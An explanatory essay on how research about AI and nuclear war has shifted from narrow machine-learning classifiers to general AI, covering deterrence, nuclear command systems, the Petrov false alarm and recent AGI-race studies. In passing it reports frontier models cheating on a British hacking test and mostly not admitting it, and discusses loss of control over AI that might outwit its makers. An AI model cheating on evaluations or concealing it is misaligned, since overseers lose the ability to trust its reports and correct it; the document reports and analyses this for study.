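# How assessments of AI and nuclear risk change from narrow machine learning to advanced general AI

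## What must a reader know about nuclear deterrence and kinds of AI?

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk study whether and how AI makes nuclear war more likely. Most of their work has focused on narrow AI, which is software that does one job, such as spotting a missile launch in satellite data, very fast but not always well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are much broader. They write software, answer questions in law and science, and work through long tasks with little supervision, so it is unclear how much of the older research still applies.

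Judging how AI affects nuclear risk takes some vocabulary from two fields that rarely overlap. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that AI specialists are not experts on deterrence and that nuclear specialists do not always keep up with AI.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200, nearly all Russian or American, were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert.

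Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by convincing them that it would bring them too much harm or be too unlikely to work. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. When both sides have this capability, striking first is suicidal, even for the side with more warheads.

Second-strike capability also limits what a strong state can demand from a weaker one. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far better, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters Russia cares about, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. This limit explains the interest in a capability gap, meaning a lead in AI large enough to give one state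 military options that its rival lacks. If such a lead removed the rival's second-strike capability, the leading state could threaten and coerce with much less to fear.

A disarming first strike would undo deterrence by destroying or blocking all, or nearly all, of an enemy's means of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could target the weapons or the networks that carry the order to fire them, and might hope that missile defences would stop the few missiles the enemy still launched.

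### Why an arsenal is hard to destroy all at once

States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them, according to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017).

Hardening protects missiles in silos, which are reinforced underground launch tubes. The United States has 450 silos and keeps missiles in 400 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on strategic nuclear forces (2026). An enemy can learn where silos are, so their safety used to depend on enemy missiles missing. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If an attacker fires one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 silos survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. A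 second warhead on each silo cuts the 20 to about two, provided that one miss does not make another more likely. Two missiles could still destroy two cities, but silos alone are no longer enough to keep an arsenal safe.

Submarines depend on hiding. The oceans are vast, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and the noise and layering of the sea distort even that. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are quiet enough to have collided with one another. The Congressional Research Service counts around 1,000 warheads on a dozen American boats in service, so an attacker who missed one boat would leave about eighty warheads intact. But concealment has failed before. Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at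 this for a while, helped by the narrow waters that Soviet boats had to pass through, but he does not think it ever came close to making a disarming strike possible.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Crews hide these mobile launchers in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and move them at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty locating Iraq's mobile missiles, though Lieber and Press argue that sensors have improved a good deal since.

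A disarming strike needs all of these searches to succeed within the same few minutes or hours, because the first explosion alerts the enemy to fire or scatter its remaining weapons. The attacker also cannot rehearse the strike against the real targets, because a rehearsal would look like the start of the war.

### How a warning becomes an order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and networks that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. The American system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on NC3 (2026). The system works in three steps.

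The first is warning. Infrared satellites watch for missile launches, and ground radars track missiles in flight. The United States compares two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one does not by itself produce a convincing alarm.

The president then joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior officers, who describe the attack and set out the options. A military aide carries a satchel with prepared war plans. The president alone decides, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the choice. Missiles from Russia need around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast need perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the other steps leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear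 Forces* (2024).

The last step is to transmit the order. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, and the order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs the nuclear forces. From there it goes to the crews of silos, submarines and bombers. Hardened satellites and relay aircraft help the order get through even if an attack has wrecked command posts on the ground.

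AI could enter at any of these points, and accounts differ on how far it already has. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning contributes to many NC3 systems, and assume it mostly supports tasks such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into NC3. He was more worried about AI in the ordinary intelligence and military systems that feed NC3. Secrecy around NC3 makes the disagreement hard for outsiders to settle.

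The short timetable matters most for launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before enemy warheads land. Launching early saves the missiles in silos, and an attacker gains little by hitting empty silos, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. American presidents have the option but need not use it, because submarines would survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early. Critics want to abolish the option because of Cold War false alarms. Its defenders reply that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both a fast and a slow response strengthens deterrence. Kristensen and Korda believe that China, by contrast, stores the vast majority of its warheads away from their missiles, and its early-warning system is still under development.

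Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. That pressure can arise in a crisis, when a government believes the other side is about to attack. It can also arise from longer-term fears, which may lead a state to launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines a stable balance as one in which a state may still deliberately choose war, but no state is forced into it.

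### From narrow machine learning to superintelligence

Almost all current AI uses machine learning. Developers give a program many examples and adjust it until its outputs fit them. Older software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand.

Narrow machine learning is AI trained for one task and unable to work outside it. The usual nuclear example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "launch" and "no launch". Real nuclear attacks have produced too little data to train such a classifier, so developers would have to use simulations.

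A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks without retraining. In a crisis, an adviser might use one to condense two hundred intelligence reports into a single page for the president. That page would shape what the president believes is happening, even though the model is not part of NC3 and has no access to a weapon. Shanahan worries that leaders may not even know that AI was involved.

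An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. Today it is usually a general-purpose model with access to a computer. In a cyber operation against a rival's military network, human operators would do little more than choose the target. The agent would look for a weak point, write code to exploit it and move from one machine to the next.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though authors set the threshold differently. A state with AGI could automate the analytical work of an intelligence agency at whatever scale its computing power allowed. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might find submarines by a method no physicist has thought of. Winter-Levy excludes that possibility from his assessment of submarines because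 inventions nobody can foresee are so hard to reason about.

Writers on nuclear risk have often left out AGI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for instance, covers only algorithms built for a specific task. This narrower scope sensibly kept the subject manageable, and it also determined which dangers the writers considered.

Two of the dangers in that literature are brittleness and automation bias. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail without warning on inputs unlike those it was trained on, or on inputs made to fool it. A launch-detection classifier trained on simulations could encounter real conditions that the simulations left out, or an enemy could feed it false signals. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who resisted this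 tendency. In 1983 a warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Petrov correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. That system used no machine learning, and the fear is that an officer with a more impressive machine would defer to it.

Misalignment and loss of control belong to the literature on general AI. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Minor cases are common. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that five leading models all cheated on hacking tasks in a British government test, and that most did not admit it when asked. This shows that a system can be good at a task and still do it in a way its makers would forbid, though cheating on a test is far less serious than seeking power over weapons.

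Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The Pentagon also uses the term for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where it means losing control of a nuclear weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than a hundred independent experts, concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and models have advanced since.

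### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

Hacking gives the clearest recent measure of AI progress. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an AI to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and the speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's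 National Cyber Security Centre titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same performance, though a government with its own model might. A nuclear command network would probably also be harder to break into than any test range. Beyond hacking, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems already passed professional exams in law and medicine and matched experts on PhD-level science questions, but still failed at some basic tasks. These systems fall short of AGI by most definitions. But a model that briefs a president and an agent that breaks into a network are now easy to imagine, and much of the older work left such systems out.

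For each conclusion in the older studies, one has to ask whether it depended on the AI being weak. The warning that a launch classifier will mistake something harmless for a missile holds only while classifiers are poor, whereas better software does not change a missile's thirty-minute flight time. Most of the studies' conclusions fall somewhere between these two cases.

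## What did assessments of narrow machine learning conclude?

The main assessments of AI and nuclear war from 2018 to 2024 describe four dangers. Warning systems might raise false alarms, officials might trust machines too much, leaders might have less time to decide, and hidden weapons might become easier to find. The same researchers also expected some benefits, including more reliable warning. Some of these conclusions depend on AI being unreliable, and others on it working very well.

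### The RAND workshops

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held in May and June 2017. Nuclear weapons specialists, AI researchers, government officials and others discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, so the results are the informed opinions of at most fifty people, many of whom disagreed with one another.

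Participants considered four courses that AI might take. Progress could level off once current techniques matured. It could continue in small steps, or it could jump suddenly, leaving AI well ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. Finally, it could lead to superintelligence.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought that the tasks most likely to upset the nuclear balance, such as telling real missile launchers from decoys, would be too hard for AI even in 2040. "Alarmists" thought AI might make existing forces vulnerable, or at least frighten rivals into thinking so, and some wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" were struck by how easily an enemy can fool machine learning, but they did not all draw the same conclusion from this. A state that can fool its enemy's tracking software has less reason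 to fear for its missiles, but a state that thinks it can fool its enemy's warning software may be tempted to attack.

Geist and Lohn thought that stalled AI progress and superintelligence had "only limited relevance" for nuclear warfare. If progress stalled, little would change. A superintelligence would either save humanity, and so prevent nuclear war, or destroy it, with nuclear weapons as just one of many available means. Geist and Lohn added that most AI experts did not seem to regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable.

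This argument applies to a world that already has a superintelligence and leaves out the years before, when one state might be getting close and its rivals would have to decide how to respond. Geist and Lohn themselves believed that a state's fears about what AI can do matter as much as what it can actually do, and that would presumably be true in those years too.

They focused on the two middle courses, neither of which is strictly narrow AI. In both, AI would far outperform people at increasingly complex tasks, including some with little data to learn from, but would still make mistakes.

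### The studies that followed

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) collected essays by 14 experts for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The contributors broadly agreed that policymakers should not worry about superintelligent machines that resist human control. They worried more that armed forces would overlook the limits of existing AI, which was brittle and produced outputs that were hard to explain. Several thought AI mostly aggravated risks familiar from the Cold War. If so, older remedies would still help, such as lowering the alert status of nuclear weapons or promising not to use them first.

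*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) is one of the most detailed studies in this literature, but it is mainly about rule-based software, which is older than machine learning and runs systems such as an airliner's autopilot. Horowitz et al. judged machine learning too immature to handle nuclear tasks without human control.

Their central prediction is that a state may accept a good deal of risk from automation if it doubts its arsenal would survive an attack, but has little reason to do so if it is confident it can retaliate. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s. It would pass authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker if someone had switched it on, its sensors detected a nuclear explosion, and it had lost contact with military headquarters. According to former Soviet officers, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who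 could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain.

Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) devotes chapters to unintended escalation, mistrust between rivals and "catalytic" war, in which a third party draws two nuclear powers into a conflict. Horowitz and his co-authors give an example of catalytic war in which a third party hacks one side's autonomous weapon during a limited war and turns it on targets that both sides had been sparing.

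Depp and Scharre (2024) asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* what it would take for a person to stay in charge of a nuclear decision in practice. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop". Depp and Scharre welcomed the promise but thought it left too much open, including whether an officer could simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack.

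### The 1983 false alarm

Many of these arguments draw on the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. Petrov was the duty officer for the Soviet satellite warning system, responsible for alerting the leadership to an American attack. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The system reported five intercontinental missiles and rated its confidence "highest".

Petrov doubted it. Five missiles seemed too few for an American first strike, and the ground radars had not picked anything up. He later recalled a "funny feeling in my gut" and said he had put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty.

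Depp and Scharre take the incident as evidence that people understand context in ways machines often do not. Geist and Lohn cite it as a reason to want more reliable warning systems, which would produce fewer such alarms.

The incident supports both readings. Petrov knew what a real attack ought to look like, and the warning system did not take that into account. But his two reasons for doubt are easy to state, and a more capable system could also check the number of missiles and compare the satellite report with the radars. It is harder to say what a machine should do when a real attack and a false alarm seem equally likely. Petrov had to choose which mistake to risk, and he would still have faced that choice with better analysis of the same data. It is also unclear how close the world came to war, because if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to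 respond.

### Four dangers and what they assume

Each of the four dangers depends on one assumption about machines and another about people or states. More capable AI could make the first assumption false without affecting the second.

| Danger | Assumption about machines | Assumption about people and states |
|---|---|---|
| False warning | Software misreads unfamiliar data, or data an enemy has manipulated | Officials act on a warning before they can check it |
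| Overtrust | Software is right often enough to win trust, but still makes serious errors | People stop checking a machine that is usually right |
| Compressed time | Software acts faster than people can follow | Governments keep up by delegating decisions or striking early |
| Exposed forces | Software can find and follow hidden weapons, or seems able to | A state that fears for its weapons raises their alert level or uses them first |

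The risk of false warning depends most on the machines being weak. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no complete defence against inputs designed to fool a neural network. Geist and Lohn noted that an attacker needs only some control over what the system observes, not access to the system itself. An enemy might, for example, believe it had found a pattern of launches that the software would classify as harmless. The error would then be a missed attack, which reportedly worries Chinese officials more than a false alarm because they doubt that their forces could detect a sudden strike in time.

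Part of the problem would remain even with excellent software. Horowitz and his co-authors point out that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate because it expects to be attacked. Its leaders may not have decided yet, in which case there is no decision to detect. More capable AI might extract more from the available evidence, but that evidence may not show what the country intends.

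The evidence is strongest for overtrust, though little of it comes from nuclear settings. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision both times, and they accepted the automated radar system's output. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems that it didn't flag, and followed it even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger.

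People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and his co-authors cite experiments in which people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm that they had seen do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after a mistake. Trust seems to depend on experience with the particular machine. A later framework in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links the risks that states take with AI to their changing beliefs about its progress. Overtrust could therefore get worse as AI improves, at least until its errors become very rare. The problem is especially difficult in a nuclear crisis, because years of good performance in peacetime are weak evidence of how a system will perform when someone may be about to attack.

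A program's results also depend on the information people give it. During the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet security service, built VRYAN, a computer program meant to compare Soviet and American strength and warn if the United States was nearing decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that the leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have found the program's numbers more persuasive than other analysis. A far better program could have reinforced the same fears if it had received the same reports and nobody had questioned them.

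The worry about having less time to decide comes mostly from conventional war. If autonomous weapons speed up the fighting, a government may fear that it will lose before it understands what is happening. It might then put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to launch, or use nuclear weapons first. A heavy conventional defeat could lead a nuclear-armed state to do the same, even if it unfolded slowly. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, contrasts this time pressure with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

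Simple software can be fast, so this danger does not require advanced AI. It arises only if governments give up time for deliberation that they might have kept. They may feel they have no choice if a rival has already automated, but that pressure would come from competition between states.

### Finding hidden weapons

The claim that AI endangers hidden nuclear forces depends on AI being very capable, and the researchers who examined it most closely doubted that AI alone would be enough. At one RAND workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate convincing fakes, disagreed because it thought nearly all machine learning could be fooled, so states would find ways to hide from it.

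Geist and Lohn also drew on a RAND model of attacks on mobile missile launchers. A launcher can keep driving after the attacker fires, so the attacker has to destroy the whole area the launcher could have reached by the time the weapon arrives. If it can drive in any direction, doubling the weapon's flight time makes that area four times as large. With a ten-minute flight, covering a single launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched missiles, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by, and even conventional weapons might work if they could arrive within a few minutes.

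Better software can find the launcher sooner, but the attacker still needs fast weapons close to the target. Moving them there would alarm the other side, which might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn therefore saw an opportunity for states to agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of one another's launchers, and to check that everyone was complying.

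Horowitz and his co-authors concluded that the risk to submarines was probably overstated. To destroy each submarine, an attacker must detect an object, establish that it is a missile submarine, locate it precisely, and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or even days. Fleets of cheap underwater drones would help less than some writers expected, because small drones have short-range sensors and limited battery life, and signals travel slowly and not very far underwater. Most of these obstacles are physical, so better software alone would not remove them.

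A state might still panic over a threat that does not exist. Geist and Lohn thought AI could be dangerous because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". Software is hard to inspect from outside, so a government cannot easily find out how good its rival's tracking system is. They give the example of Poseidon, also called Status-6, a nuclear-powered drone torpedo with a very large nuclear warhead. Russia developed it out of concern that American targeting and missile defences would leave it unable to retaliate. Russia's concern was not mainly about AI, but its response shows that a state that doubts its deterrent may go as far as building a new kind of nuclear weapon.

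### The claimed benefits

According to the same assessments, AI could make nuclear war less likely if it worked well. Better analysis of satellite and radar data could reduce false alarms. Faster processing could leave leaders more time to think. More resilient communications could reassure a government that its orders would get through after an attack, and so reduce the pressure to launch early.

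Older automation had already helped in this way. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and the United States reportedly set its missiles to land in the ocean. Horowitz and his co-authors believe leaders were comfortable with this partly because computers could restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. But some Russian missiles would reportedly switch back to their American targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could have started a war.

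Geist and Lohn also suggested that better intelligence could build confidence between rivals. If each side could see that the other was not preparing an attack, both might manage with fewer weapons. This would work only if both had similar capabilities and neither had hostile plans. A state that fell behind would feel exposed, and one that was very confident in its predictions might take provocative steps that it would have avoided if it were less certain.

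Their most unusual proposal was for a state to share the software that advises it in a crisis with its adversary, so that each would know what the other's software would recommend. They acknowledged that the adversary could then provoke the state right up to the point where the software would recommend escalation.

These benefits depend on reliable machines, so more capable AI should strengthen the case for them. They also depend on governments using the machines with restraint. A leader who gains five minutes from faster analysis may use the time to think, or may expect the next decision five minutes sooner. Workshop participants thought the riskiest time would come just after AI acquired a new ability, before anyone knew its limits. They expected the risk to decline as the technology matured, though that assumes a long enough pause between new abilities for people to learn the limits of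 each.

Neither Geist and Lohn nor Horowitz and his co-authors said whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. Later writers seem to have been more pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a search with the chatbot Perplexity that returned several hundred results published since 2022, most of them negative. The count is rough and excludes views from the US military and work on using AI to verify arms control, both of which might be more optimistic.

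### Do recent assessments still assume narrow AI?

In an assessment published in January 2026, Sethi, a nuclear policy researcher in New Delhi, warns that AI could help an attacker find nuclear forces, interfere with command networks, speed up a crisis and make rivals overestimate each other. She does not discuss language models, AI agents or AGI. She describes AI as a fast processor of data that lacks experience, intuition and creativity, "however smart or intelligent it may be". She also thinks deterrence is fairly robust, because no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon that might be used in retaliation.

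In September 2025, Shanahan also discussed AI agents and the use of language models to help analysts frame a problem. He considered even the most advanced language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He expected AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks, but wrote that machines cannot replicate human common sense or understanding of context.

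Shanahan and Sethi therefore both expect the same limit to last, even though Shanahan is considering much broader systems. If they are wrong, the case for human control would have to rest on something other than people's better judgement, such as the need for someone to be accountable for the decision. By then a few writers had begun to ask what would happen if AI overtook people in general ability.

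## When and why did writers on nuclear risk turn to general AI?

AI researchers and philosophers were writing about superintelligence and world power long before most nuclear specialists took an interest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that international relations scholars who study AI and war have "focused overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. Work on AGI and nuclear deterrence became common only in 2025.

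### Early writing on superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whoever first built a superintelligence might be able to take over the world. He also thought a state might go to war to stop a rival from building one. Three years later, participants in the RAND workshops discussed superintelligence, but Geist and Lohn set it aside.

Other AI researchers looked to nuclear history for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. One of the earliest, a 2015 study by Katja Grace, covers the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed. Grace was interested in how scientists might prevent a catastrophe. Early works on strategy, by contrast, often dealt with military AI.

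Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of nuclear war assume narrow AI and how many assume general AI. Hatz's review is the closest to a count of this literature, but it covers works that use nuclear history to recommend AI policy and groups them by policy problem, so it does not measure the turn to general AI.

Rendall and colleagues give no count either, so "overwhelmingly" is their judgement from reading the field. Their footnotes partly support this judgement, since much of the work they cite on superintelligence appeared in philosophy journals, think-tank reports, unpublished papers and blogs. The summary of earlier research in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is also consistent with it, since that summary is mostly about autonomous weapons, rushed decisions and opaque machines.

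### From Aschenbrenner to Rendall

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He urged the United States to compete hard for superintelligence, partly because he thought a comfortable lead would let it slow down and make sure that its AI did what people intended. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires China not to attack while the United States builds superintelligence, and then to give way. Also in 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

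Aschenbrenner's essays helped spread the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. A state could hardly have such an advantage while its rival's nuclear weapons could still destroy its cities.

Defence researchers took up the subject in 2025. In March, Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), drew on a RAND paper published in February. Mitre warned that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", shift power between states, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act independently, and cause instability. Around the same time, Dan Hendrycks, Eric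 Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

In September, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The contributors broadly agreed that traditional arms control does not suit AGI, but they disagreed about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. One of the editors was Michael Horowitz, whose 2019 study dealt mainly with rule-based software.

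OpenAI's contribution was *AI and International Security* (February 2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues. They studied systems that plan, reason and coordinate, and deliberately left out narrow uses such as image recognition. OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments taking its products seriously, though the paper mostly lists things that nobody yet knows.

Brands's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), an edited volume of eighteen chapters, followed in July. In a review, Alnajar quotes Brands's view that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Another contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase any lead. Alnajar points out that the book has no Chinese or Indian contributors. This is a weakness, because whether an American lead is stabilising depends a good deal on how the Chinese government sees it.

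Even so, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI's effect on US-Chinese rivalry had received "comparatively less rigorous attention" than other questions about the technology. Rendall and colleagues made a similar complaint in October.

### From one machine to the balance of power

The older studies usually examined how one use of AI inside one country's forces, such as a launch classifier, might go wrong, while the newer work examines what happens when one country has far better AI than another.

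Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. Horowitz and his co-authors had doubted that better software alone could expose submarines, but an AI that does physics might come up with better sensors. The tenfold figure is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

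They also ask who would have such AI. If building it takes far more computing power than anyone has used so far, perhaps only the United States and China could do so, and other states might fall further behind. If it takes little, small groups might use it to develop destabilising weapons. The pace of improvement also matters. A state has little reason to attack a rival's AI projects if it is falling behind slowly, but much more if it expects the rival to make a sudden and decisive jump.

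*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast with nuclear deterrence in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize must exceed 910. Reliable retaliation therefore makes attacking irrational for almost any prize. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it in every domain, so holding back no longer makes a catastrophe less likely.

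This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance. If the loser kept a few missile submarines that the winner could not find, it could still retaliate, and the ordinary nuclear calculation would apply again.

Rendall and colleagues add that a state could win the race and still lose control of what it had built. They describe three dangers in a race between the United States and China:

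- **Being overtaken.** At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.
- **War.** Governments might automate nuclear decisions to keep up. They might also misjudge the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than missiles, or fear that it was about to tip against them.
- **Loss of control.** Racing leaves less time and money for safety research, and the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

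The last two can move in opposite directions. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that did so would have less reason to start a preventive war but would also do less to keep AI under control.

Nuclear strategy has no close equivalent to an AI that resists its owners. Iskander Rehman, who studied deterrence at RAND, writes for the Modern War Institute that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also means controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers.

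This is why Rendall and colleagues see less value in an American lead than Brands does. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They also argue that no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI, so safety research is worth sharing. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

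### Why interest grew after 2024

Language models made general AI much easier to take seriously. Pruet and colleagues describe the leading AI of 2016 as highly capable but narrow, and its high point as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. The abilities of today's general-purpose models have tended to improve together, so the first country to cross one important threshold might cross many at about the same time.

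Experts also began to expect advanced AI sooner. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that most AI experts did not seem to think superintelligence was imminent. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Pruet and colleagues think the exact date hardly matters for policy, because even ten years is short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

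RAND's work on AGI also drew new money from philanthropic backers, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all of whom had supported work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND now has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which has run hundreds of crisis simulations for officials, executives and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on exercises in which players advise on an American security crisis caused by advanced AI.

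RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The 2025 collection supports this to some extent, since it includes an essay in which the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. Funding can still affect which questions people study, so the sudden growth in publications on AGI is weak evidence that the danger has grown.

### Two kinds of expert

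Pruet and colleagues spoke with 18 senior figures in security, science and economics, and report that none was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security. Shanahan told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap."

More contact between the AI and nuclear fields might help. Pruet and colleagues point out that Cold War thinking about deterrence relied on technical advice from nuclear scientists, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for AI researchers to play a similar role.

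Part of the disagreement is about method. People who expect superintelligence tend to start with the AI and infer that military power will follow, while deterrence specialists start with the weapons and an enemy who responds. Rehman, for instance, expects superintelligence to "accelerate and distort" deterrence without ending it, because AI would also help states hide their forces with tools such as decoys and fake sensor data.

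Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them. If the comparison is right, it undermines confident predictions of a disarming strike as much as confident reassurance. But it applies only to an AI vastly more intelligent than people. For a less intelligent AI, it is still better to go through the obstacles one at a time, as Rehman does.

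### Is AGI too vague to assess?

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is a good reason to take superintelligence seriously, but it does not help anyone estimate how superintelligence would affect a submarine fleet.

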